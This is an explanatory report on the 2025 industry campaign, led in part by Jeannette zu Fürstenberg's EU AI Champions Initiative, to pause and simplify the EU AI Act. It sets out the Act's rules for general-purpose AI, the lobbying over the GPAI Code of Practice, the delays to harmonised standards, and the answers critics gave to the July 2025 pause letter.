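# Criticism of Jeannette zu Fürstenberg's and industry's campaign to weaken the EU AI Act

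## The campaign for a two-year pause and the rules it concerned

The AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, came into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties begin in stages over several years. On 3 July 2025, a month before the duties for the models behind chatbots were due to start, several dozen European business leaders asked the European Commission to postpone the Act's main remaining duties for two years. They made the request through the EU AI Champions Initiative, an alliance that the Berlin-based investor Jeannette zu Fürstenberg had started that February. Civil-society groups, lobbying watchdogs, AI safety advocates and some members of the European Parliament objected that delay or looser rules would serve large companies and make AI less safe. US technology companies also lobbied over the Act in those months, and much of the criticism of industry lobbying was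 about them rather than the European alliance.

### What the Act requires, and from when

A general-purpose AI model (GPAI model) can do many kinds of task, and other companies can build it into their products. As a rule of thumb, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model counts as one if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The provider is the company that puts the model on the EU market under its own name, wherever that company is based. The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the text of the four duties that fall on providers:

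- They must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request. The main authority is the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI models.
- They must tell downstream companies, which build products on the model, enough about its abilities and limits for those companies to meet their own duties under the Act.
- They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rights holders who have reserved their works from data mining.
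- They must publish a summary of the content they used for training.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model is a GPAI model with systemic risk. This class covers the most capable models, and the Act presumes that a model belongs to it if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A provider that reaches the threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission, and may argue that its model is not among the most capable. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

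*Article 55*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, places further duties on providers of these models. They must evaluate the models with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce EU-wide risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the hardware they run on against attack.

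The articles are short and do not specify how much testing or documentation is enough. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that outside experts drafted for the Commission, was meant to provide that detail for GPAI models. A provider can follow the Code to show that it complies. Otherwise, it must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

High-risk AI systems come under separate rules. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives as examples software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and AI that serves as a safety part in a product such as a surgical robot. Their providers must, among other things, manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and reach a suitable level of accuracy and cybersecurity. Before selling a system, they must complete a conformity assessment, which AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), a copy of the original law, defines as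 the process of showing that the system meets the requirements. European standards bodies were to provide the practical detail in harmonised standards, and a system that follows these is presumed to comply.

The calendar below, from Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* and the Commission's pages, shows the dates before the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, amended the Act.

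| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new GPAI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Fines for GPAI providers; duties for most high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for GPAI models already on the market before August 2025; duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

For the first year, therefore, the duties applied to GPAI providers but the Commission could not fine them. Its enforcement powers did begin on 2 August 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The Commission can now demand documents, examine models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

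### Zu Fürstenberg and the EU AI Champions Initiative

Zu Fürstenberg is a venture capitalist. She was a founding partner of La Famiglia, a Berlin firm that invested in startups and merged with the much larger US firm General Catalyst in 2023. She is now president of General Catalyst and runs its European business. Sifted, a news site about European startups, reported in 2025 that the firm managed more than $33 billion and had about 90 companies in its European portfolio. In her own profile on General Catalyst's site, *Jeannette zu Fürstenberg*, she mentions "various lobbying efforts" on behalf of entrepreneurs and a part in the debate on the AI Act.

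Her business interests overlap with the subject of that debate. Her speaker's page from the Federation of German Industries (BDI), *Jeannette zu Fürstenberg*, lists her on the advisory boards of Mistral, Helsing, Parloa and Legora. Mistral, a French company, develops GPAI models. General Catalyst led its €468 million funding round in June 2024, according to Sifted (2025). Parloa sells AI for customer service. The heads of Mistral and Parloa signed the July letter, as did those of Black Forest Labs, in which General Catalyst holds a stake, and Personio, one of her early investments. Helsing, a defence company, did not sign. The Act exempts AI made exclusively for military use.

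She had also campaigned against the Act before it was law. In June 2023 she signed *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), an open letter to the EU institutions about Parliament's draft. Krempl and Hahn, in *Business Leaders Sound the Alarm*, counted more than 150 signatories. The letter objected that the draft would regulate foundation models (roughly what the Act now calls GPAI models) heavily, whatever people used them for. The signatories predicted that innovative companies would leave Europe and investors would withdraw. They wanted a law confined to broad principles, with an expert EU regulator to apply and update them. They also said that transparency in development and safety tests before release were essential. Mistral's three founders signed, as did Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. Twenty of the 58 people who signed the July 2025 letter had also signed this one, so the later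 campaign partly continued an older disagreement about whether the law should regulate models at all.

The EU AI Champions Initiative had a wider purpose than changing the Act. Zu Fürstenberg and her firm, General Catalyst, launched it with more than 60 companies at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. In *Launching the ‘EU AI Champions Initiative’* (2025), the firm described itself as the initiative's leader and proposed faster adoption of AI in European industry, shared infrastructure and data, public education and simpler regulation. About 20 investors in the group said they would invest €150 billion in European AI over five years. Talks with Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and several heads of government followed directly after the launch. The initiative had more than 140 member companies by June 2026.

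Asked about regulation in an interview with Sifted that spring, zu Fürstenberg said, "It's not necessarily any specific act in isolation that's a problem." She said the problems were unclear rules, missing guidance and unintended effects. She did not single out the AI Act or call for a pause in that interview.

### Two letters in four days

The first letter came from outside the initiative. Johannes Schildt, founder of the Swedish health company Kry, began drafting it in late June 2025, after Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a freeze on the Act. Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025) published it on 30 June with close to 30 signatories, including the investor Harry Stebbings, leaders of the AI companies Synthesia and Lovable, and Max Junestrand, chief executive of Legora, another company that zu Fürstenberg advises. MLex's *European CEOs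 call to pause EU AI Act* reported that they wanted the Commission to stop the rollout until companies had legal clarity. The signatories warned that a rushed start would be a "ticking time bomb".

Larger companies backed the letter of 3 July, and its request was more exact. The signatories asked von der Leyen and three other members of the Commission for a two-year "clock-stop" on both the GPAI duties due that August and the high-risk duties due in August 2026. Counted from the original dates, this would have moved the start of the GPAI duties to August 2027 and of most high-risk duties to August 2028. The full text is on the website of the EU AI Champions Initiative. The companies wanted time to prepare, and they wanted the Commission to use the pause to simplify the rules for both GPAI models and high-risk systems. They said they had detailed proposals ready. Their request for simpler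 rules made the pause a first step towards changing the Act's content.

They did not ask for repeal. They wrote that AI must "of course, be subject to simplified and practical regulation" and counted "regulatory guardrails" among Europe's advantages.

Reports differ on how many people signed. SiliconANGLE's *Europe’s biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU’s landmark AI Act* (2025), drawing on the *Financial Times*, counted 44 chief executives. AFP's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) counted 46 executives, and heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* also counted 46, but included the heads of forums and associations. DIGIT counted 49. The list on the initiative's website later reached 58, of whom 52 signed for companies, five for trade or startup associations and zu Fürstenberg for the initiative itself. The counts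 probably differ because signatures kept arriving after publication and some reporters counted only company bosses. By the time the list reached 58, more than 110 organisations supported the initiative, so it is wrong to treat every supporter as having asked for the pause.

Neither Google nor Meta is on the list, although some accounts name them as signatories. Kroet's *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* reported on the day of the letter that Google was among the companies asking for a grace period on the Code of Practice. Google's parent company and Meta both belong to CCIA Europe, a lobby group that TNW's *‘Europe is not the US’* (2025) listed among those calling for a postponement. Only a few signatories run companies that train their own GPAI models, most clearly Mistral and Black Forest Labs. Most run companies such as Airbus, Mercedes-Benz, BNP Paribas, Carrefour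 and Lufthansa, which the Act would affect mainly as users of other companies' models, or as makers and users of high-risk systems.

### The case for a pause

Industry's strongest argument was that the Code of Practice was late. In the Act's preamble, EU lawmakers wrote that codes of practice should be ready by 2 May 2025 so that providers could demonstrate compliance on time, evidently thinking that companies needed about three months. On 3 July, thirty days before the rules were due to apply, the Code was still unpublished. A provider could read the Act and start work, but it could not know which tests or documents the AI Office would accept, and a company that guessed wrong would have to redo the work.

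The date for high-risk systems was further off, but manufacturers design products well before selling them, and the harmonised standards were unfinished. Some people in Parliament who did not want to reopen the law accepted this point. In Tech Policy Press' *Addressing Questions Over Europe's AI Act, Digital Sovereignty and More*, a colleague of the German MEP Axel Voss said that standards and national authorities would not be ready in time and that there were good reasons to discuss delays. The colleague meant short delays and opposed a long pause.

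Companies also complained that they could not tell which duties were theirs. Hugo Weber of Mirakl, a French e-commerce software company whose chief executive signed the July letter, told Sifted in *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025) that his company was comfortable with 90 percent of the Act. He had trouble with the distinction between a provider, which has the heavier duties, and a deployer, which uses a system. A deployer that makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system becomes its provider. The Act defines this as a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose, but a company that adapts a bought-in system every few weeks still has to judge each time whether its changes meet that definition. Weber feared that regulators in 27 countries would judge this differently. That worry applies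 mostly to high-risk systems, which national authorities supervise, while the AI Office alone supervises GPAI models.

Other EU laws add to the uncertainty. The July signatories wrote of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations" without naming any. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a commissioned white paper based on interviews, points to the Act's overlap with EU rules on medical devices, machinery and financial services. It reports that small and medium-sized companies often struggle to work out which rules cover a given product.

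Smaller companies had a further reason to want more time. Much of the cost of compliance, such as legal advice and documentation, is fixed, and startups have less revenue to cover it. Julia Elf, who co-founded a company with Schildt, made this argument to Sifted, saying that the "bigger players will probably be fine", while startups might move abroad or lose investors, leaving the market to fewer companies. On this view, a hurried start would favour the US companies that European politicians wanted to challenge. Weber, by contrast, worried that those companies might withhold their newest models from Europe, putting businesses that build on them at a disadvantage.

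The July signatories linked their case for a pause to Europe's place in the world economy. They argued that AI would reshape manufacturing, energy and defence as steam power once reshaped industry, and that confusing rules would slow its use across the economy and the growth of European AI companies. They appealed to Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, whose report on European competitiveness had set much of the Commission's agenda. *Draghi joins calls to pause EU AI Act* (Nugent, 2025) reports that he came round to their request in September 2025, when he called the Act a "source of uncertainty" and backed a pause.

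Governments and the Commission also considered a delay. Poland raised a possible pause at a meeting of EU ministers on 5 June, and the Czech Republic wanted at least two years, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. The Commission had said in June that it was open to pausing the law if the tools for compliance were late, as MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025) noted. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for the Act, said she would consider postponement only if the Code was not ready in time. The Commission published the Code three weeks before the GPAI duties began and, as King & Spalding reported, ruled out a pause.

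## Objections to industry influence on the general-purpose AI rules, March to June 2025

The dispute over industry influence on the AI Act began before the EU AI Champions Initiative asked for a pause. From March to June 2025, lawmakers, lobbying watchdogs and AI researchers objected that companies were weakening the Code of Practice while outside experts were still writing it. They mainly criticized large US providers of general-purpose AI models, such as Google, Microsoft and Meta.

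### The drafting of the Code

In September 2024 the Commission appointed thirteen experts to write the Code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three with the risks of the most capable models. The chairs included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch MEP. According to *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025), the AI Office chose the thirteen for their expertise and independence, including a lack of financial interests.

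The experts repeatedly published a draft, collected comments and revised the text. They received 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) reports about 1,000 participants. The chairs also held separate workshops with providers of general-purpose AI, but planned extra workshops for civil society and downstream companies only in the last round of drafting.

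The third draft, published on 11 March 2025, made assessing several risks voluntary. According to Fortune's comparison of the three drafts, the first two required providers of GPAI models with systemic risk to consider large-scale discrimination. The first also required them to consider large-scale disinformation, and the second large-scale manipulation that threatened democratic values, such as election interference. In the third, the experts moved discrimination and risks to democratic processes to a list "for potential consideration". Loss of control over a model and harmful manipulation of people stayed on the compulsory list.

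Defenders of the change wanted the Code to stay close to the safety frameworks companies already used. They also thought that harm to people's rights arises mostly in finished products, and that a "systemic" risk must come from a model's unusually strong capabilities. CDT's *Civil society’s urgent warning*, a letter from 16 organisations and individuals, answered each point. The signatories wrote that only one of the company frameworks seriously addressed human rights and child sexual abuse material, another risk that had become optional. They added that the way a developer trains a model can create risks to people's rights before anyone builds a product on it.

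### The lawmakers' letter

On 25 March 2025, eight people who had negotiated the Act wrote to Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen. Seven were current or former MEPs who had handled the law for their party groups:

- Brando Benifei and Petar Vitanov, of the centre-left S&D
- Axel Voss and Deirdre Clune, of the centre-right EPP
- Svenja Hahn, of the liberal group Renew
- Kim van Sparrentak and Sergey Lagodinsky, of the Greens/EFA

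The eighth, Carme Artigas, had negotiated for the member states during Spain's presidency of the Council.

The signatories based their legal argument on the Act's definition of systemic risk, which includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole as well as to health and safety. They thought the experts had confused how a model is classified with what its provider must assess. In their reading, a model's capabilities or reach determine whether it counts as a GPAI model with systemic risk, but once it does, its provider must assess every systemic risk it may pose, regardless of why it was classified that way. They also cited rulings of the EU's Court of Justice that legislators must set a law's essential rules themselves rather than delegate them. They concluded that a code can explain how to assess a risk but cannot make the assessment optional.

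The definition partly supports the experts. It describes a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of GPAI models, and far weaker models can discriminate too. But it also names fundamental rights, so it is hard to defend a reading that lets providers skip those risks altogether. The point about the Court is less direct, because the Code is voluntary and does not change the law. Oliver and colleagues had themselves written that gaps in the Code did not free providers from assessing systemic risks. But in practice, a provider that followed the Code would have had little reason to examine a risk marked as optional.

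Benifei met the AI Office's staff on the day of the letter and was hopeful afterwards. The experts later reversed part of the change. The final Code requires providers to consider risks to fundamental rights and to society when they identify the systemic risks their model poses. They must all assess four named risks, which do not include discrimination: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

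Lagodinsky took a similar argument to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application* that he objected that the Code excuses providers from supplying energy data the Act requires. According to the Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, the Commission had replied that it could only judge the Code as a whole. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in February 2026, and it was still running that spring.

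### The watchdogs' investigation and complaint

On 30 April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor corporate lobbying, published a joint investigation titled *Coded for Privileged Access*. They interviewed insiders, some of them anonymous, and analysed lobbying papers, including confidential ones that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU governments.

The investigators found that nearly 400 organisations had joined the process. Fifteen US companies made up almost half of those invited to the providers' workshops. About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops and, according to the investigators' sources, never received the minutes. In the general meetings, they submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten with the most votes. Participants could not unmute themselves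 or write comments during a meeting. Civil society had one workshop, after the third draft, and a participant from the rights group Article 19 recalled hearing there that only minor changes were still possible.

Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and said that everyone had used the same channels. The Commission's announcement of the third draft contradicts the claim about channels, since it offered GPAI providers dedicated workshops. There was a case for such workshops, because the experts needed to know what was technically feasible. Google had complained in January that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. They did outnumber developers, but most of them had little chance to speak.

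Some European companies had the same access, including Mistral, whose chief executive, Arthur Mensch, would sign the July letter. Three days before the letter, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) pointed out in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that Mensch had earlier blamed Europe's problems on fragmented markets and slow adoption of AI rather than on regulation.

Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Oueslati, of the think tank The Future Society, wrote that a few US companies had also obtained exclusive access to the latest text. They thought some EU officials had given these companies leverage by treating their signatures as the measure of the Code's success. A company could then demand changes in return for signing. Meta had announced in February that it would not sign, months before the text was final. Nemitz and Oueslati wrote that the Commission could make the Code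 generally valid without any signatures.

The best evidence that lobbying changed the text concerns discrimination. Google and Microsoft had asked, in identical wording, for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional risk, and the third draft made it one. The experts also softened the copyright rules. Earlier drafts called for "copyright due diligence" on datasets acquired from others, but the third asked only for "reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information. Google had requested a "reasonable efforts" standard in its *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* (2025). It sent that paper to Germany's finance ministry on 17 February, according to the Bundestag lobby register's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle* (2025).

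A change that matches a company's request was not necessarily made because of it, since the experts were weighing hundreds of other comments. Lobbying probably helped to weaken the provisions on discrimination and copyright, but the companies did not get everything they wanted. Google objected in February to compulsory risk assessments by third parties, but the experts kept outside assessment in the third draft, and in April Microsoft was still asking them to make it optional. In July, civil-society groups still described the Code as "heavily influenced by industry" in EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025).

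In June the two watchdogs complained to the Ombudsman that consultants hired by the Commission to support the drafting had conflicts of interest. According to *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025), the French consultancy Wavestone was helping companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. The Italian consultancy Intellera belongs to Accenture, which earns substantial revenue from generative AI services. The Commission's tender rules excluded bidders with conflicting interests that might harm their work on the contract.

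The business ties are well documented, but their effect on the Code is unclear. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultants prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. The consultants did not write the Code, but this work could have affected what the experts read. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the watchdogs consulted, said that such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest but could still be a political problem.

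The complaint appears to have had no published result. In spring 2026, Anjinho described three open inquiries into AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*, and none was about the consultants. A different complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory had prompted one of the inquiries, into how the Commission oversees the writing of harmonised standards.

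### The scientists' letter and the burden on small companies

On 25 June 2025 more than 40 academics and civil-society organisations wrote to Commission President von der Leyen. They included the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu, an AI researcher and an economist respectively, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code*, published by CAIDP, one of the signatories, quotes their charge that major general-purpose AI providers had "drastically scaled back transparency and the rigour of safety-testing". The signatories asked for compulsory third-party testing and 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit. Catelijne Muller, who signed as president of the Dutch organisation ALLAI, rejected the idea that rules stifle innovation, comparing it in ALLAI's *Open Letter* to saying that nobody can build a car if it must have brakes.

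Two model releases in spring 2025 support the charge about transparency. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing a safety document for it, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying the model was not at the frontier. Neither case shows how much private testing the companies did.

The signatories also argued that weaker rules for GPAI providers would shift compliance work to startups and other small companies. For example, a company with ten employees might sell software that sorts job applications and is built on another company's model. As the provider of a high-risk system, the company must manage the risk of discrimination and document how. It can submit the same CV under different names and compare the scores. If the scores differ, it needs to know whether its own instructions or the model caused the difference. It cannot inspect the training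 data, and it may not know what tests the model's provider ran. When that provider updates the model, the company has to test again.

Suppose a thorough test of the model for discrimination costs €50,000, an invented figure. If the provider runs the test once and shares the results, 500 downstream companies can use them. If it doesn't, and each company commissions its own test, together they pay €25 million for much the same information. In this case, the burden on startups, which supporters of the pause also cited, is a reason to keep the duty on the large provider.

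The third draft made this outcome more likely. The signatories of the letter published by CDT pointed out that a provider that had not selected an optional risk could argue that it owed downstream companies no information about that risk.

The shift would have been only partial. Article 53 still required GPAI providers to give downstream companies relevant information about their models. The hiring company would still have had to test its own product, because the results also depend on its instructions and the applications it receives. Its legal duties would have stayed the same but cost more to meet. Some small companies also had an interest in lighter rules, since a company that modifies a model can take on a GPAI provider's duties. Oliver and colleagues wanted to limit those duties to the modification.

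### The GPAI providers' replies

Microsoft argued that the experts had gone beyond the Act. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), which it sent to Germany's economy ministry in April, the company noted that the Act's preamble allows either internal or external testing, and that the Act requires reports of serious incidents but not of "near-misses". Microsoft was right about the wording on both points. But its argument rests on the same principle as the lawmakers' letter, that a code may neither add to the Act nor take anything away from it. That principle counts against making risks to fundamental rights optional.

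Microsoft said that a strict requirement for outside testing would be hard to meet because there were few qualified assessors and no settled standards for judging them. But a provider has a commercial interest in the results of tests on its own models. The final Code requires outside evaluation with exceptions, for instance when a provider has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

The companies also feared for their trade secrets. Google objected to disclosing detailed parameter counts and descriptions of its training infrastructure, and Microsoft to explaining unusual model designs and its methods for producing synthetic data. This concern is stronger for information that would become public or go to downstream companies, some of which may be competitors, than for documents that only the AI Office sees, because the Act obliges the Office to keep them confidential. Giving some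 figures as ranges, as Microsoft proposed, would have withheld little from regulators. Leaving out the methods for synthetic data would have been a greater loss, since such data can pass on the faults of the model that generated it.

The complaint about excessive detail was partly justified. Microsoft's *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* (2025) opposed a commitment to spend a fixed percentage of engineering hours on safety work. Such a figure measures effort rather than safety. Google criticised the draft's performance indicators, and the experts dropped them in the third draft.

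Other requests would have removed useful information. Microsoft thought a list of permitted high-risk uses might confuse downstream companies, but a maker of hiring software would need to know whether the model's provider allows that use. Microsoft also wanted to limit safety tests to the languages a provider claims to support. A model that could answer in Slovak might then go untested in Slovak because its provider did not advertise the language. The demand for less prescriptive rules also conflicts with the July letter's complaint that companies did not know what the rules required, because flexible wording leaves more for each company to interpret.

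When the final Code appeared in July, Bitkom (2025), a German digital industry association, called it simpler than the first drafts and closer to the law, but still too bureaucratic. The Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft among others, welcomed the Code's protection of trade secrets, according to Agence Europe's *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). The lobby group CCIA Europe said the Code still placed a "disproportionate burden" on AI providers.

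## Answers to the pause letter, July 2025

Critics answered the letter of 3 July within a week. On 9 July, 43 organisations, including Amnesty International and the European consumer organisation BEUC, and nine individual experts sent the Commission the open letter on EDRi's website. The most detailed reply, *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025), followed on 10 July. Laura Caroli had worked for ten years for Brando Benifei, one of the MEPs who negotiated the Act. Risto Uuk heads EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation that took part in drafting the Code.

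None of these critics named zu Fürstenberg. Caroli and Uuk criticised the companies in her initiative as a group, and the 43 organisations wrote only of "parts of industry".

### Readiness of the rules

Caroli and Uuk argued that companies did not need the Code to know their duties, which are set out in Articles 53 and 55 of the Act. Companies had known the text and the starting date since the summer of 2024. The Code was a voluntary aid, and it was already finished when the drafters gave participants, including GPAI providers, an overview of the final text on 3 July, the day of the pause letter. The Commission published the Code a few hours after their article appeared.

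Once the Code was published, the letter's stated reason for delaying the GPAI duties, that the Code had "yet to be released", no longer applied. A smaller complaint still held, because providers had 23 days with the final text instead of the three months lawmakers had planned, and their legal departments could not work from an overview given at a meeting.

The Act already gave companies time to adjust. Older models had until August 2027 to comply, the same date the letter proposed for new ones, and the Commission could not fine anyone before August 2026. Caroli and Uuk expected the AI Office to give companies that signed the Code time to implement it, and to begin with a dialogue with those that had not signed. The short notice therefore mattered mainly to companies launching a new model in the second half of 2025, whose complaint was fair but hardly justified a two-year delay.

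By 6 August OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the Code and Google had promised to, while Meta had not, according to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). Those signatures suggest that the companies with the most to do under the Code thought they could comply, or at least that refusing would be worse for them.

These answers did not help companies that made high-risk systems. Caroli and Uuk defended only the GPAI rules, and their argument that the Act itself sets out the duties is much weaker for high-risk systems. Article 9, for example, requires providers to reduce risks until the remaining risk is "acceptable", but the Act does not say how a maker of hiring software should measure that. Harmonised standards were supposed to explain how, but none existed in July 2025.

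The completion date for the standards had been slipping for a year. The Commission originally wanted them by 30 April 2025. On the day the Act came into force, *Deadline for AI standards to be postponed, EU standards chief says* (Brandstätter, 2024) reported that the chair of the standards committee already expected to finish only at the end of 2025. The following April, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the work would run into 2026, according to CEN and CENELEC, the two European bodies responsible. In September they told member states to expect the first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026, according to slides in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). The duties were to begin on 2 August 2026. Even a finished standard brings no presumption of compliance until the Commission has assessed it and listed it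 in the EU's Official Journal.

A company can comply without standards, but it then has to work out and defend its own method. Adam Leon Smith writes in a newsletter that this is more complex and costly. He gives the example of radio equipment, where nearly all manufacturers had to plan on paying an outside assessor instead of checking their own products until harmonised cybersecurity standards arrived in 2025.

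The July signatories were right that the date for high-risk systems was unworkable, but the two-year pause they asked for is harder to defend. Standards due in late 2026, plus some months for the Commission's assessment and for companies to adapt their products, would justify a delay of a year or perhaps somewhat more. The signatories did not explain why the pause should last two years, or why GPAI models needed the same pause when their Code was weeks away.

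The signatories also wanted to use the pause to simplify the rules, which worried the 43 organisations more than the new dates did. The organisations said the Commission's first "omnibus" package, a bundle of amendments presented as simplification, had greatly weakened EU law on corporate sustainability. They feared the same for the AI Act and asked for an impact assessment and a public consultation before any change. The letter left out the companies' detailed proposals, so outsiders could not judge whether they wanted clearer rules or weaker ones. Caroli and Uuk added that delay would itself reduce legal certainty and penalise companies that had prepared on time. A fixed new date would have done little damage to certainty unless it came with an open-ended revision, which would have left companies in 2025 unable to know which rules they would face in 2028.

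### Responsibility for the late standards

The 43 organisations called it "especially regrettable" that companies cited the missing standards, because industry was "mainly responsible" for the delay. They gave no source for that sentence. They cited Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), a study of the joint CEN and CENELEC committee that writes the standards, for their related claim that industry heavily influenced the standards.

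The committee does not publish its membership. The researchers searched LinkedIn and similar sources for people who said they belonged to it, or whom colleagues described as members, and found 143:

| Employer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55 percent. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for US ones, including four each from Microsoft and IBM.

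The Commission has given two different accounts of the committee's makeup. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), written that January, acknowledged that industry had the majority and put the number of experts at more than 200, so the LinkedIn sample missed many of them. Later, answering the Ombudsman's inquiry into the standards, the Commission cited a questionnaire from that spring in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half. The two counts may conflict less than they seem to. The watchdog counted every consultant as industry because consultants need not reveal their clients, while some consultants may have described themselves as independent in the questionnaire. Company employees alone were a minority in the watchdog's sample too.

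A headcount cannot show who delayed the work. One official on a national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people followed the drafting in practice and at most five wrote the text. Large companies can afford to be among them. They can also join the national bodies of several countries at once. One expert recalled that people from seven countries who made similar points turned out to have the same line manager.

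The study does contain one direct account of industry causing delay. Large US companies pressed the committee to adopt an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for quality management. Other experts objected that it covers how an organisation runs itself, whereas the Act regulates products. The European Commission also found it unsuitable because it addresses risks to the organisation, not the risks to people's health, safety and rights that the Act covers. The argument delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected, without offering proof, that the companies were stalling on purpose to keep the work at the international level, where civil society has less of a presence.

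That dispute cannot explain the whole delay. In October 2025 the quality management standard was about to go out for public comment, while CEN and CENELEC (2025) were setting up a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. In their September slides, the standards bodies had instead blamed the technical difficulty of writing the first standards of their kind, the time it takes to reach consensus, and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard. They had reason to avoid blaming their own members, but the explanation is plausible. Smith notes that EU standards for medical devices and machinery were also late, and that one cement standard has been under revision for over a decade.

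The Commission had a part in it too. It first requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was published, and replaced the request in 2025 to match the final law. Its officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the level of detail, the scope and how the standards fitted together.

The evidence therefore does not support "mainly responsible". Large companies made the delay worse in at least one important case, but the companies in the documented dispute were American and did not sign the July letter. One signatory, Philips, does appear in the watchdog's study. It had two people on the European committee, and the Dutch national committee included more Philips branches than civil-society organisations. The study contains no allegation that Philips delayed anything.

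In *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil-rights group, called it "hypocritical" for economic actors to cause delays and then use them to reopen the discussion. The same distinction applies to this criticism, which would be reasonable if aimed at a company that had blocked a draft but is a poor answer to a software firm that has never sent anyone to the committee and still needs the standard.

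### Mensch's earlier remarks

Caroli and Uuk also accused the campaign of inconsistency. Mistral's Arthur Mensch had signed the letter, but according to them he had said three months earlier that regulation was not Europe's problem. Nemitz and Oueslati had cited the same remarks before the letter appeared.

Mensch had taken a milder position four months earlier. *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that he thought the Act premature and too focused on technology, but "in a workable state" and not Europe's biggest problem at the time. ITdaily's *Mistral CEO Europe must invest more in AI* reports similar remarks from his speech at a trade fair in Barcelona.

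Mensch does not appear to have explained the change. One possible reason is that in March he could still expect the Code by the start of May, but by July it was two months late. He may also have thought the law workable and less pressing than other problems, yet still wanted more time. But the signatories of the July letter also called EU rules unclear and asked for those on GPAI models to be simplified, which is hard to reconcile with "workable". The criticism damages Mensch's credibility on the GPAI half of the request. It does not affect the argument about missing standards or the credibility of the other 57 signatories.

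### Who stood to gain

Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory said the Commission's focus on competitiveness and deregulation was putting fundamental rights at risk "in favour of Big Tech's corporate interests", IAPP reported. Yet no large US technology company had signed the July letter. A pause might still have helped such companies, depending on which duties it suspended.

The 52 companies on the EU AI Champions Initiative's list fall roughly into three groups. The group sizes are approximate because some companies could fit more than one.

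| Group | Examples | Duties a pause would have postponed |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of GPAI models (2) | Mistral, Black Forest Labs | GPAI duties for new models |
| Younger technology companies (about 30) | Personio, Parloa, Mirakl | Duties for any product that counts as high-risk |
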